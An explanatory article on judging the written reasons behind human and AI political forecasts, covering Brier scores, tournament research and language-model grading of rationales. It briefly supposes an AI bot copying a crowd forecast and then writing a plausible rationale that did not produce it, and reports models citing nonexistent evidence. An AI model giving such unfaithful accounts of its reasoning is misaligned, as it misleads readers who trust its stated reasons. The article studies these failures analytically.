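# Grading the Written Reasons Behind AI Forecasts

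## Forecasts, rationales and what it means to be right for the wrong reasons

Judgemental forecasting means estimating the probability of an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a government falling or a central bank cutting rates. On public forecasting sites and in research tournaments, forecasters often submit a written rationale explaining the probability they chose. Once the outcome is known, a simple formula is enough to grade the probability. Grading the rationale is much harder, and few people tried to do it at scale until language models could read text in bulk.

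AI systems now produce both forecasts and written reasons for them. Since 2024, Metaculus has run forecasting tournaments in which bots built on large language models answer questions about politics, economics and many other subjects. The bots' scores are improving, but a forecast can be right even when its stated reasons are false, had no effect on the probability given, or leave out the people whose decisions determined the outcome. Better scores therefore don't by themselves show that the bots' rationales reflect an understanding of politics.

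### The parts of a forecast

In early September 2025 the French prime minister, François Bayrou, faced a confidence vote within days that he might well lose, and President Emmanuel Macron could respond by dissolving parliament. Good Judgment Open made this a public forecasting question, *Will early elections for the French National Assembly (Assemblée Nationale) be called* (2025), with a deadline of 8 November 2025.

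A question like this needs a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what will count as a Yes. Here, the rule required a dissolution of the Assembly under Article 12 of the French constitution, whatever the date of the vote that followed. A dissolution on 7 November would have counted, even though the French would have voted weeks later, but one on 9 November would not. The deadline matters just as much. Metaculus' *Will French president Emmanuel Macron call another snap legislative election before 2026?* (2024) covered almost eighteen months, and in November 2025 Good Judgment Open opened a new version that ran to August 2026. Someone with a settled view of Macron could reasonably give the three questions three different probabilities.

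Suppose a forecaster answers the September question with 10% and writes this rationale: "Bayrou will probably lose, but Macron can name another prime minister without an election. Presidents of the Fifth Republic have dissolved the Assembly only six times since 1958, so the starting probability for any two-month window is low. The crisis justifies raising it somewhat." The past cases used to set such a starting probability are called a comparison class, and the frequency of the event among them is the base rate. The question closed "No".

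A bot's forecast has the same parts. Metaculus runs dozens of in-house bots on one shared prompt, which supplies the question, its background, the resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. The model then has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It writes its rationale and, on the last line, a probability. Many current models first produce a reasoning trace, a longer step-by-step text that is separate from the rationale. Each bot usually runs the prompt five times and submits an aggregate of the five probabilities, so the probability that Metaculus scores may differ from the one given with any particular rationale.

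### Scoring the number

The most common grade for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance that Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if Macron had done so. He did not, so the forecaster scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

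The 70% forecast may have been a mistake, but this one outcome cannot establish that, because a forecast of 70% already allows for a No three times in ten. The outcome also cannot establish that the 10% forecast was right. If the real chance of a dissolution was 10%, 10% was the best possible answer, and it would still have scored 0.81 one time in ten.

A little algebra separates the luck from the error. If the real chance of the event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the score to expect on average is

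*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is uncertainty in the world, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error. If *p* is 10%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.09 and one who answers 70% averages 0.45. But nobody observes *p*, so a single score doesn't show how much of it was due to error.

Because of luck, even a perfect grade for a rationale may match the result of a single forecast only loosely. Suppose half the forecasters in a group answer 10% and half answer 40%, on questions where the real chance is always 10%. Suppose also that a grader can always tell from the rationale alone which kind of forecaster wrote it. The event still happens one time in ten, and then the worse forecaster gets the better score, a squared error of 0.36 against 0.81. Across single forecasts on separate questions, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the forecasters'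 accuracy is only about 0.25. If each forecaster answers 25 unrelated questions and we compare the grader's verdicts with their average scores, the correlation rises to about 0.79, because some of the luck averages out.

The same rise appears in real data. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score about 55,000 rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament for signs of good and bad reasoning. The combined reasoning score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of the single forecast. The correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season was 0.51 among people who had answered at least ten questions. Averaging presumably reduces noise in the text scores as well as in the outcomes, so outcome noise may not account for the whole rise. Still, the correlation of 0.19 is much weaker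 evidence against the reasoning scores than it seems.

A forecaster's average shows whether that person generally reasons well, but someone has to read the rationale to tell whether a particular correct forecast had good reasons behind it.

### Good and bad reasons, good and bad outcomes

Suppose a second forecaster also answered 10% in September 2025, reasoning that Article 12 still barred Macron from dissolving the Assembly and allowing 10% for a legal surprise. Pairing each rationale with each possible outcome gives four cases.

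| | Macron calls no election (10% scores 0.01) | Macron calls an election (10% scores 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning:** he can replace Bayrou without a vote, and dissolutions are rare | Right for good reasons | Unlucky: this is the one time in ten that the forecast allowed for |
| **Bad reasoning:** Article 12 still forbids a dissolution | Right for the wrong reasons | Wrong, and for a reason anyone can now see: Macron used a power that the forecaster thought he lacked |

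The left-hand column is what happened, and there the two forecasters have identical scores.

The mistake in the lower row is realistic. Article 12 forbids a new dissolution in the year after a snap election. Macron's last snap election ended in July 2024, so the bar lapsed in July 2025, two months before Good Judgment Open asked its question. In a forecast on Metaculus's version of the question, which opened in July 2024, the same sentence about Article 12 would have been correct and important. A model trained on a lot of French commentary from 2024 might well repeat it after it had stopped being true.

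Flawed reasoning behind a correct forecast doesn't matter for that question, but it does for the next one. The second forecaster will be just as confident that Macron won't dissolve the National Assembly when a crisis gives him every reason to do so.

The table simplifies real rationales. Most contain several claims, some true and some false, and a false claim may not have affected the forecast at all, so "bad reasoning" needs a more specific definition.

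### Soundness, faithfulness and actor modelling

There are at least three separate ways for the reasons behind a correct forecast to fall short.

*Soundness* requires that the facts in the rationale be true, that the forecaster could have known them at the time, and that together they support the stated probability. (Coherence, a weaker requirement, requires only that the text and the probability lean in the same direction.) The condition about time is easy to overlook. Bayrou's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, took office on 9 September 2025, so a rationale dated 3 September that discusses Prime Minister Lecornu includes something true that no honest forecaster could have known on that date.

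*Faithfulness* means that the rationale reports the considerations that actually produced the forecast. *Actor modelling* means reasoning from what the people or organisations involved want, know, believe and expect of one another.

A rationale can be sound and still be unfaithful. A bot might copy a crowd forecast of 10% on the French question, then write the paragraph about replacing Bayrou and the six dissolutions since 1958. A fact-checker would find no errors in it. But the bot would have answered 10% whatever the history of the Fifth Republic, so a reader who thinks the paragraph's reasoning produced the forecast is mistaken.

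The Article 12 rationale is the opposite case, faithful but unsound. The forecaster did arrive at 10% because of the supposed legal bar, as stated, but the bar had lapsed.

A rationale can also be sound and faithful without any actor modelling. Six dissolutions in 67 years imply a probability of a little under 2% for a 66-day window. A forecaster who answers 2% and shows this calculation has given true facts and an honest account of where the number came from. But the rationale contains no view of Macron, and the forecast would have been the same under any other president. This is often a good way to forecast, and it did very well on the French question.

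A rationale can also be full of actor modelling and still be unsound. In January 2026 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, dissolved the lower house three months into her tenure. The German Marshall Fund's *A Roll of the Dice* (2026) reports that her approval ratings had been hovering around 70%. A leader that popular has an incentive to try to turn approval into seats before it fades. A forecaster who expected Macron to call an election for the same reason in September 2025 would have been reasoning about a leader's wants and expectations, but the reasoning would have been unsound because Macron was deeply unpopular.

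Readers cannot tell from the probability alone which kind of reasoning lies behind it. Good Judgment Open's *Will the UK Parliament be dissolved before 12 December 2026?* (2026) concerned Keir Starmer, a prime minister with a large majority, dismal ratings and no need to face voters until 2029. In February 2026 the crowd put the probability of a dissolution at about 13%. One forecaster might have reached that figure by thinking about what Starmer stood to lose, and another by looking up how often governments with large majorities call early elections.

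### How AI forecasters now compare with people

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports the newest head-to-head comparison, run by Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means that the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened, while a 0.26-point gap means about a quarter of one percent less. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten.

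Other comparisons also suggest rough parity, though how much they prove is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in that comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

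### From a good score to a claim of understanding

Scores like these show that a system can forecast what politicians will do about as well as the best humans. They are weaker evidence than they seem that the system has a good model of politicians, because there are several other ways to get a good score.

A forecaster can be right simply by betting on the status quo. Metaculus reminds its in-house bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on it, and in the spring 2026 tournament 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. Answering 33% to all of them would have earned an average Brier score of about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Knowing the status quo for a *particular kind* of event helps far more, as the calculation about French dissolutions shows, and it still requires no thought about the person in charge.

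A forecaster can also get a respectable score on some ForecastBench questions by staying close to a price that other people worked out. These questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants see the current market price. In a forum analysis of the leaderboard as it stood in August, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters who had scored worse than the price they were shown. After correcting for having tested 527 forecasters, the analysis found none that had demonstrably beaten it. The superforecasters' median forecast had not demonstrably beaten it either, so the failure is not specific to machines.

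*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may be right because it memorised the answer in training (a form of leakage) or relied on an unsupported causal story, or while citing evidence that does not exist. The paper therefore scores the outcome, the evidence and the reasoning separately.

Diligence may explain much of the rest. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes its agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He thinks the machines' main advantage is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates and detailed analysis, and he now believes subjective judgement matters less than he used to think. If he is right, AI forecasters may have reached parity largely through sound reasoning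 that has little to do with inferring what people are thinking.

A forecast based on the frequency of past dissolutions is fine for someone who only wants to know whether there will be an election. The problem comes when people treat the resulting score as evidence that the forecaster can do other work. A party leader deciding whether to bring down a French government wants to know what Macron would do if it fell, and what he would do if the opposition offered him a deal first. The frequency of past dissolutions is little help with the second question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions of this general kind about a year earlier, the AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Those were older systems, and the institute is working on a new measurement.

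Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents AI rationales to readers. It lists political forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and prints the AI systems' reasons as supplied. Readers who know that such systems score well will be inclined to trust the reasons as much as the forecasts, although only the forecasts have a track record.

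## What tournaments found about human rationales and accuracy

Long before bots wrote rationales, researchers asked whether people who explain their forecasts well also forecast accurately. Much of their evidence comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that ran for four forecasting seasons between September 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched it after a National Academy of Sciences report called for a record of how accurate analysts' probabilities were.

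Five university-based groups competed to submit the most accurate probabilities, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's margin over the simple average of the crowd to training, teams and prediction markets, elite teams of "superforecasters", and better formulas for combining forecasts.

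### Who forecast, and what they wrote

The forecasters were atypical volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, describes the first two seasons. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were 83% male, with an average age of 36. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, so the only reward for being right was a place on a leaderboard.

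IARPA chose the questions. One was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, and another was whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt between early October and the end of November 2011. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, and the project averaged their scores over the days the question was open. It used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question this is double the score defined earlier, so a 75% forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625. The average forecaster scored 0.30, and spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.53.

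Some forecasters were reliably better than others. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, then followed both groups over the remaining 174. The gap between them averaged 0.54 standard deviations and lasted for two years. This suggests that accuracy was not mostly luck, so researchers could look for signs of skill in the forecasters' rationales.

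Rationales in ACE were short. Untrained people working alone averaged between 24 and 36 words, depending on the season, and superforecasters averaged between 60 and 83. Many forecasters wrote almost nothing. In the first season, roughly 1,800 people forecast outside the prediction market, but only 69 of them made ten forecasts with rationales of at least ten words. Findings about rationales in ACE therefore describe people who chose to explain themselves.

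### The CHAMPS KNOW checklist

The project also taught people how to forecast, through training named CHAMPS KNOW after a ten-item checklist. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, gives the full checklist.

| Letter | Instruction | How it might apply to the French question of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: find similar past cases and calculate base rates | Presidents have dissolved the Assembly six times since 1958 |
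| H | Hunt for information and share it | Find out how each party means to vote on Bayrou |
| A | Adjust and update, with an explanation | Say why Bayrou's defeat moves the forecast from 10% to 15% |
| M | Models: explain any mathematical or statistical model used | Project seats from the polls, to see what an election would cost Macron |
| P | Post-mortem: learn from past failures and successes | Reread one's own forecasts about the 2024 dissolution |
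| S | Select the right questions to answer | Skip the question if research is unlikely to improve on a guess |
| K | Know the power-players: who has influence, and how will they use it? | Work out what Macron wants and which options he has |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | Check whether Article 12 still bars a dissolution |
| O | Other perspectives: look for blind spots | Consider whether mass protests could force his hand |
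| W | Wildcards and black swans | Leave some probability for a shock, such as a presidential resignation |

The first six items draw on probability theory and research into cognitive bias, and the last four draw on theories of political behaviour, including game theory. K comes closest to actor modelling, which needs separate evidence.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over a control group. They could not say which items caused the improvement and left that question to future research. The best clue was that people who more often reported using comparison classes forecast more accurately. But they reported this by ticking boxes after the fact, and people are poor at describing their own thinking. Researchers had to measure the text itself to find out what forecasters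 had actually written.

### Measuring text before language models

The simplest method is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program widely used in psychology, has word lists for dozens of categories and calculates what share of a text's words falls into each. "Maybe" and "perhaps" count as tentative, "did" and "ago" as focused on the past, and "will" and "soon" as focused on the future. The program doesn't account for the meaning of a sentence, so "There is no perhaps about it" scores as tentative.

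Psychologists have long graded texts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, a measure meant to capture how a writer handles competing views. At level 1, the writer sees the matter in one dimension, as simply right or wrong. At level 3, the writer develops at least two perspectives, at level 5 connects them explicitly, and at level 7 works through complicated trade-offs between them. A program called autoIC estimates the grade.

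Karvetski and colleagues give two examples of rationales scored by AutoIC, both about whether North Korea would test a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster, whose rationale scored 1.5, wrote that the country had fired missiles in May, was not afraid to do so and would probably do it again. Another, whose rationale scored 4, described a cycle of provocation and aid, argued that a distracted Donald Trump might tempt Kim Jong Un into another launch, and weighed this against the risk of trouble with China.

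The program also splits complexity into two kinds. Dialectical complexity is tension between opposing considerations, marked by words like "however", and elaborative complexity is multiple reasons for the same side, marked by words like "moreover". Earlier research had linked dialectical complexity to lower confidence and elaborative complexity to higher confidence. Because political forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident, Karvetski and colleagues expected only dialectical complexity to predict accuracy.

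No existing tool detected comparison classes, so the researchers built one. They took 100 questions from a later IARPA tournament and chose two rationales for each, one that used a comparison class and one that didn't. Pairing rationales by question kept the program from learning, for example, that the word "gold" signals a comparison class merely because people quote past prices when they forecast gold. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the words that distinguished the two kinds of rationale. The most useful words included "year", "last", "average" and "between". The model's score, from 0 to 1, is the estimated probability that a rationale contains a comparison class.

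To check the program, one of the researchers graded 332 further rationales by hand without seeing its scores. The two sets of grades correlated at 0.52, so they shared about a quarter of their variance. That is decent for averages over many rationales but rather poor for judging a single one. Even so, in the fourth season of ACE, the program's scores correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.33) than the boxes the forecasters ticked themselves (0.15).

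### What accurate forecasters write

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) started with 426,909 predictions on 441 yes-or-no questions from the public site Good Judgment Open. They removed predictions whose rationale was missing, very short or mostly quotation, and predictions by people with fewer than five usable rationales. This left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 forecasters. They adjusted each Brier score for the difficulty of the question and compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst.

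The best forecasters wrote longer rationales, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47 for weaker forecasters. They used more numbers, quotations and expressions of uncertainty, and their tone was less emotional. They also wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. Good forecasters were more likely to use phrases such as "it seems unlikely", while bad forecasters were more likely to use "will continue to".

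Zong and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell good forecasters from bad by text alone. Their strongest model was right 74.5% of the time on the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, where guessing would give 50%, and 65% of the time on the 1,000 best and 1,000 worst, who made up nearly the whole group. In a more practical test, the model ranked new forecasters using only the first rationale each had written. Of its top 100, 67 were in the better half of forecasters, compared with 62 when people were ranked by the Brier score of that same first forecast. One rationale therefore predicted skill at least as well as one outcome did, and it was available before the outcome, but a single outcome is very weak evidence of skill.

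Karvetski and colleagues ran two studies, published in a journal in 2022. In both, they averaged each text measure over a person's rationales and correlated the average with that person's accuracy. The first study covered 485 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who made 27,507 forecasts in IARPA's 2019 tournament. They worked individually but could see one another's forecasts and rationales. The second covered 69,263 first forecasts on 481 questions from the Good Judgment Project's four seasons in ACE, grouped into 1,948 forecaster-years (one person in one season). The table shows the correlations from both studies beside the differences on Good Judgment Open.

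| Feature of the rationale | Good Judgment Open, best 500 against worst 500 (Zong and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk workers, 2019 (Karvetski and colleagues) | ACE (Karvetski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Not measured | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | Not measured | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Length | Higher | 0.12 | Positive |
| Tentative words | Higher | 0.17 | 0.03 (not significant) |
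| Quotations | Higher | No significant link | Positive |
| Focus on the past | Higher | 0.13 | Positive |
| Focus on the future | Lower (with the present) | −0.09 | Negative |

Comparison classes and dialectical complexity were the best predictors of accuracy. Length confounds these scores because a longer rationale has more room for every feature. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, length correlated above 0.70 with the comparison-class score and with every complexity score. In both studies, only comparison classes, dialectical complexity and overall integrative complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did.

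None of these effects is large. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between people, and 0.20 for 4%. The ACE correlation of 0.32 pools untrained people working alone with trained teams and with superforecasters, whom the project had selected for their past accuracy. Some of that correlation must come from differences between these groups. The Mechanical Turk workers were not divided into such groups, and their correlation was 0.18, even though Karvetski and colleagues built the classifier on rationales from that same tournament.

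The results for tentative language are mixed, which is a reason not to read too much into any one marker. Tentative language was associated with higher accuracy on Good Judgment Open and among the Mechanical Turk workers, but not in ACE. Training made people more accurate but less tentative.

### What training and teams changed

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team, which gives stronger evidence of the effects of training and teamwork than a correlation would. Team members had to justify their forecasts to one another. In Karvetski and colleagues' regressions, training improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations and teamwork by 0.18. Training added about 16 words to a rationale and teamwork about 9.

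Training and teamwork also shifted the content of rationales towards what the best forecasters wrote. At equal length, each raised the comparison-class score by 0.02. Teamwork raised dialectical complexity by 0.08 on its seven-point scale, twice as much as training did. Even counting the extra words, training raised the comparison-class score of an average rationale only from about 0.20 to about 0.24, which suggests a weaker effect than the "strong" increase Karvetski and colleagues describe. A model using all the text features together could tell a trained person's rationale from an untrained person's, when both worked alone, only 60% of the time. That figure is inflated, because Karvetski and colleagues tested the model on the same rationales they had used to fit it.

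In the fourth season, the project told some trained forecasters that it would judge them by how well their rationales followed CHAMPS KNOW, not by their accuracy. Fellow forecasters' ratings were part of the grading. Individuals graded this way wrote 62 words, compared with 46 for other trained individuals, and team members wrote 73, compared with 54 for members of other trained teams. At equal length, this grading raised the comparison-class score by as much as training did. Yet the individuals were no more accurate than other trained individuals (0.00 against 0.01 standard deviations above the average), and the teams were slightly less accurate than other trained teams (0.18 against 0.21). A regression over all four seasons estimates a small accuracy gain of 0.04 from the grading.

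So people can add features associated with good forecasting to a rationale without forecasting noticeably better. Language models can do this even more easily, because they will add base rates and words like "however" to any paragraph on request.

### Arguments instead of words

Word-based measures also don't capture how the parts of an argument fit together. For example, swapping the clauses on either side of "so" in "Macron can name another prime minister, so he has no need of an election" reverses the premise and the conclusion without changing any word counts.

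FORECAST2023, a corpus of forecasting rationales by Kamila Górska, John Lawrence and Chris Reed, addresses this by dividing each rationale into separate claims and marking how they relate, including which claims support others and which conflict with them. The annotation would mark "Macron can name another prime minister" as a reason to expect no election. If the forecaster added that the new government might fall just as quickly, that would be marked as an objection to the reason. A reader can then see whether the forecaster answered the objection, and whether the conclusion rests on several independent reasons or on a series of steps that must all hold. AutoIC gives credit for the word "however" but doesn't detect any of this structure.

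Argument mapping is laborious because relations between claims are much harder to mark reliably than words are to count. A map also doesn't show whether better-built arguments go with better forecasts. Górska, Maguire and colleagues (2025) examined that link in *Argumentative Strategies and Forecasting Success*.

### From good forecasters to good forecasts

The evidence does not show that comparison classes and attention to opposing views make forecasts accurate, or that a forecast is probably good if its rationale contains them.

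Good forecasters differ from others in several ways that could also affect their writing. Mellers and colleagues found that accuracy correlated at 0.23 with a test of abstract reasoning and at about 0.2 with tests of political knowledge. Someone who knows a lot of French history will mention past dissolutions of parliament more often, and will also know things about French politics that they don't write down. A grader could then tell from the rationale that the forecaster is knowledgeable, even though it leaves out the knowledge that made the forecast good. Karvetski and colleagues controlled for length in some of their analyses, but not for intelligence or knowledge.

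The training experiment avoids part of this problem because participants were randomly assigned to receive the training. It shows that an hour of instruction changes both the rationales and the accuracy of the forecasts. But the same hour also taught people to average several estimates and to beware of overconfidence, and either could improve a probability without changing the rationale. Comparison classes are a plausible cause of the gain, but nobody has isolated how much they contributed.

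Applying findings about forecasters to single forecasts is even riskier. Suppose Anna uses a comparison class in 80% of her rationales and Ben in 20% of his. Anna's Brier score averages 0.15 whether or not she uses one, and Ben's averages 0.25 whether or not he does. If each writes 100 rationales, the forecasts with a comparison class average 0.17 and those without average 0.23. Using a comparison class helps distinguish Anna from Ben, but it doesn't help identify which of Anna's forecasts to trust.

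To study differences within one person, Zong and colleagues compared the error of each forecast by 19 financial analysts with that analyst's usual error. Each analyst had made at least 100 forecasts of company earnings, which can be wrong by small or large amounts. Their strongest type of model correctly classified forecasts as accurate or inaccurate from their text 64% to 71% of the time. The notes with accurate forecasts referred more to the past, as they did among the geopolitical forecasters. But an analyst's less accurate forecasts came with more uncertain language, whereas on Good Judgment Open it was the better forecasters who used more of it.

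Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, and that each person is nonetheless more likely to be right when they feel sure. This is plausible, but their direct check is weak. Across the 19 analysts, those who hedged more tended to have smaller average errors, but the correlation was only −0.24, which could easily arise by chance with so few people. The analysts may also have hedged most about companies whose earnings are hard to predict, in which case the wording reflects the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the reasoning. The change of subject from elections to earnings could also account for some of the reversal.

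Karvetski and colleagues (2026) tested a composite of the older text measures on single ACE forecasts as well as on forecasters' averages. But a correlation across many people's single forecasts still includes differences between forecasters' habits.

None of these measures checks whether a rationale is true. The forecaster who believed in September 2025 that Article 12 still barred Macron from calling an election might have written, "Macron last dissolved the Assembly in 2024, and in the past the one-year bar has always held. However, a legal surprise is possible." This rationale refers to the past, sounds like a comparison class, and contains a "however" and a hedge. Changing "one-year" to "two-year" would make the rule itself false without changing any score in this literature.

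## Scoring reasoning patterns with a language model

Researchers can use a language model to look for kinds of reasoning directly because, unlike a program that counts words, it can process the meaning of a sentence. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). A language model scores each rationale for sixty reasoning patterns, and a regression combines the scores into one number. The rationales came from ACE, so the researchers could also retest the older text measures on the same forecasts.

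### Sixty patterns and one prompt

The researchers described each pattern in a sentence or two of plain English and predicted whether it would be associated with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. They finalised the list and the predictions before scoring the full dataset. The patterns came from the tournament's own training materials, earlier research on forecasting and the wider psychology of judgement. The researchers later sorted them into six families.

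| Family | Patterns | Example expected to go with better accuracy | Example expected to go with worse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | 11 | None | Gut Based: relies on instinct without evidence |
| Analytical reasoning | 13 | Scenario Reasoning: explores more than one plausible future | None |
| Alignment and discipline | 10 | Timing: takes account of the time left before the deadline | Adjusting Up: raises a baseline probability for a reason other than time |
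| Evidential sourcing | 8 | News or Data Remote: uses a source that takes some searching to find | None |
| Integrative reasoning and cognitive framing | 13 | Dialectical Reasoning: weighs factors that point in different directions | FOG Based: consists mostly of vague generalities with few facts |
| Attitude and uncertainty management | 5 | Actively Open Minded: seeks out contrary evidence | Guessing: admits that the forecast is mostly a guess |

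Some of the predictions had a low standard for good reasoning. For example, the researchers expected even a forecaster who takes a source at face value to do better than average, because they thought using some information was better than making unsupported assertions.

ACE produced 424,764 rationales, but many explain nothing. The stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept only the first rationale each person wrote on a yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words.

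They then sent each rationale to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a prompt that also contained the question, the possible answers, the resolution criteria, the date, the forecaster's probability and all sixty descriptions. GPT-4o scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. The prompt included no worked examples or keyword lists. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $400, or less than a cent per rationale.

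Like the older measures, the sixty patterns do not capture whether a claim is true. A rationale scores high on the Fact Based pattern if it consists mostly of checkable details, but GPT-4o is not instructed to check them.

The grader receives the forecaster's probability, which the older programs did not use. This matters most for a pattern called Forecast and Rationale Align, a test of coherence. A rationale scores 2 only if the outcome it presents as most likely has the highest probability and the text sounds about as uncertain as the number implies. Using the probability also makes the comparison with the older programs a little uneven, since any advantage for EQMs could come partly from the extra information.

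### Turning sixty scores into one

Karvetski and colleagues could have added up the good patterns and subtracted the bad ones. Instead, they estimated how much each pattern should count from the forecasts themselves, which required a measure of how accurate each forecast was. They used

relative accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

where the crowd's forecast is the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question, each from a different person. If the crowd is at 20%, a forecaster answers 10% and the event does not happen, the result is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If the event does happen, it is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. A positive number means that the forecaster beat the crowd. Comparing people with the crowd keeps a hard question from making everyone who answered it look bad. In the ACE sample, 43% of forecasts beat the crowd, 48% did worse and the rest tied.

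The researchers then used LASSO, a form of linear regression, to predict relative accuracy from the pattern scores. LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (actual accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ Σ |weight|

The first sum is the usual prediction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ controls its strength. The penalty gives a weight of exactly zero to any pattern that adds little, which shortens the list and makes the regression less likely to fit noise. A rationale's composite score is the accuracy that the regression predicts for it. The researchers split the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and scored the fifth, then repeated this for each group so that no forecast was graded with weights learned from its own outcome.

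Before fitting, they dropped 10 patterns that almost never appeared, including Fermi Breakdown (splitting a problem into smaller estimates and combining them) and Source Credibility and Reliability (assessing how much to trust a source). Of the remaining 50 patterns, 19 received a nonzero weight for predicting single forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Macron will dissolve the National Assembly, and writes: "Macron will definitely not call an election. He would lose seats, and his own allies are begging him not to." The table scores this invented rationale on five patterns, using the published weights. The weights apply to standardised scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is from the average. For simplicity, assume every pattern has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so scores of 2 and 0 are two standard deviations above and below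 average.

| Pattern | Predicted link with accuracy | Score | Reason for the score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Confidence | Negative | 2 | "Will definitely not" | −0.019 | −0.038 |
| Confirmation Bias | Negative | 2 | Gives evidence for one outcome only | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Neutral | 2 | Treats an election as out of the question | 0.011 | 0.022 |
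| Forecast and Rationale Align | Positive | 1 | Favours No, but 25% does not fit "definitely" | 0.023 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning | Positive | 0 | Mentions no past cases or data | 0.001 | −0.002 |

The contributions add up to −0.038. An average rationale scores −0.045, so this one's composite score is −0.083 if it is average on everything else. The regression predicts that this forecast will do 0.083 worse than the crowd.

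The forecaster could raise the alignment score to 2 and add 0.046 to the composite score by changing the probability from 25% to 3%, without editing the text. Adding a sentence about the six dissolutions since 1958 and what they imply might raise Statistical Reasoning from 0 to 2, but would add only 0.004. The composite score is therefore a poor way to find out whether a forecaster used a base rate. The small weight on Statistical Reasoning doesn't prove that base rates are unimportant, because other patterns that tend to appear alongside them may already account for their effect.

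Oddly, Extreme Confidence lowers the weighted score and Inevitable or Impossible raises it, though the same phrase can trigger both. Karvetski and colleagues had not predicted a direction for the second pattern, because such language can reflect either justified confidence or overstatement.

### How well the scores predict accuracy

A composite of 122 older text features, built in the same way as the EQM score, had a correlation of only 0.06 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.19 for the EQM score. The correlations with forecasters' average accuracy were 0.39 for the composite and 0.51 for the EQM score.

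Earlier research had mostly compared people, but the retest also examined single forecasts. The program for detecting comparison classes, which Karvetski and colleagues built for their earlier study, was again the best of the older features at distinguishing better forecasters from worse ones, with a correlation of 0.28. But no older feature had a correlation above 0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and thirteen individual EQM patterns did better.

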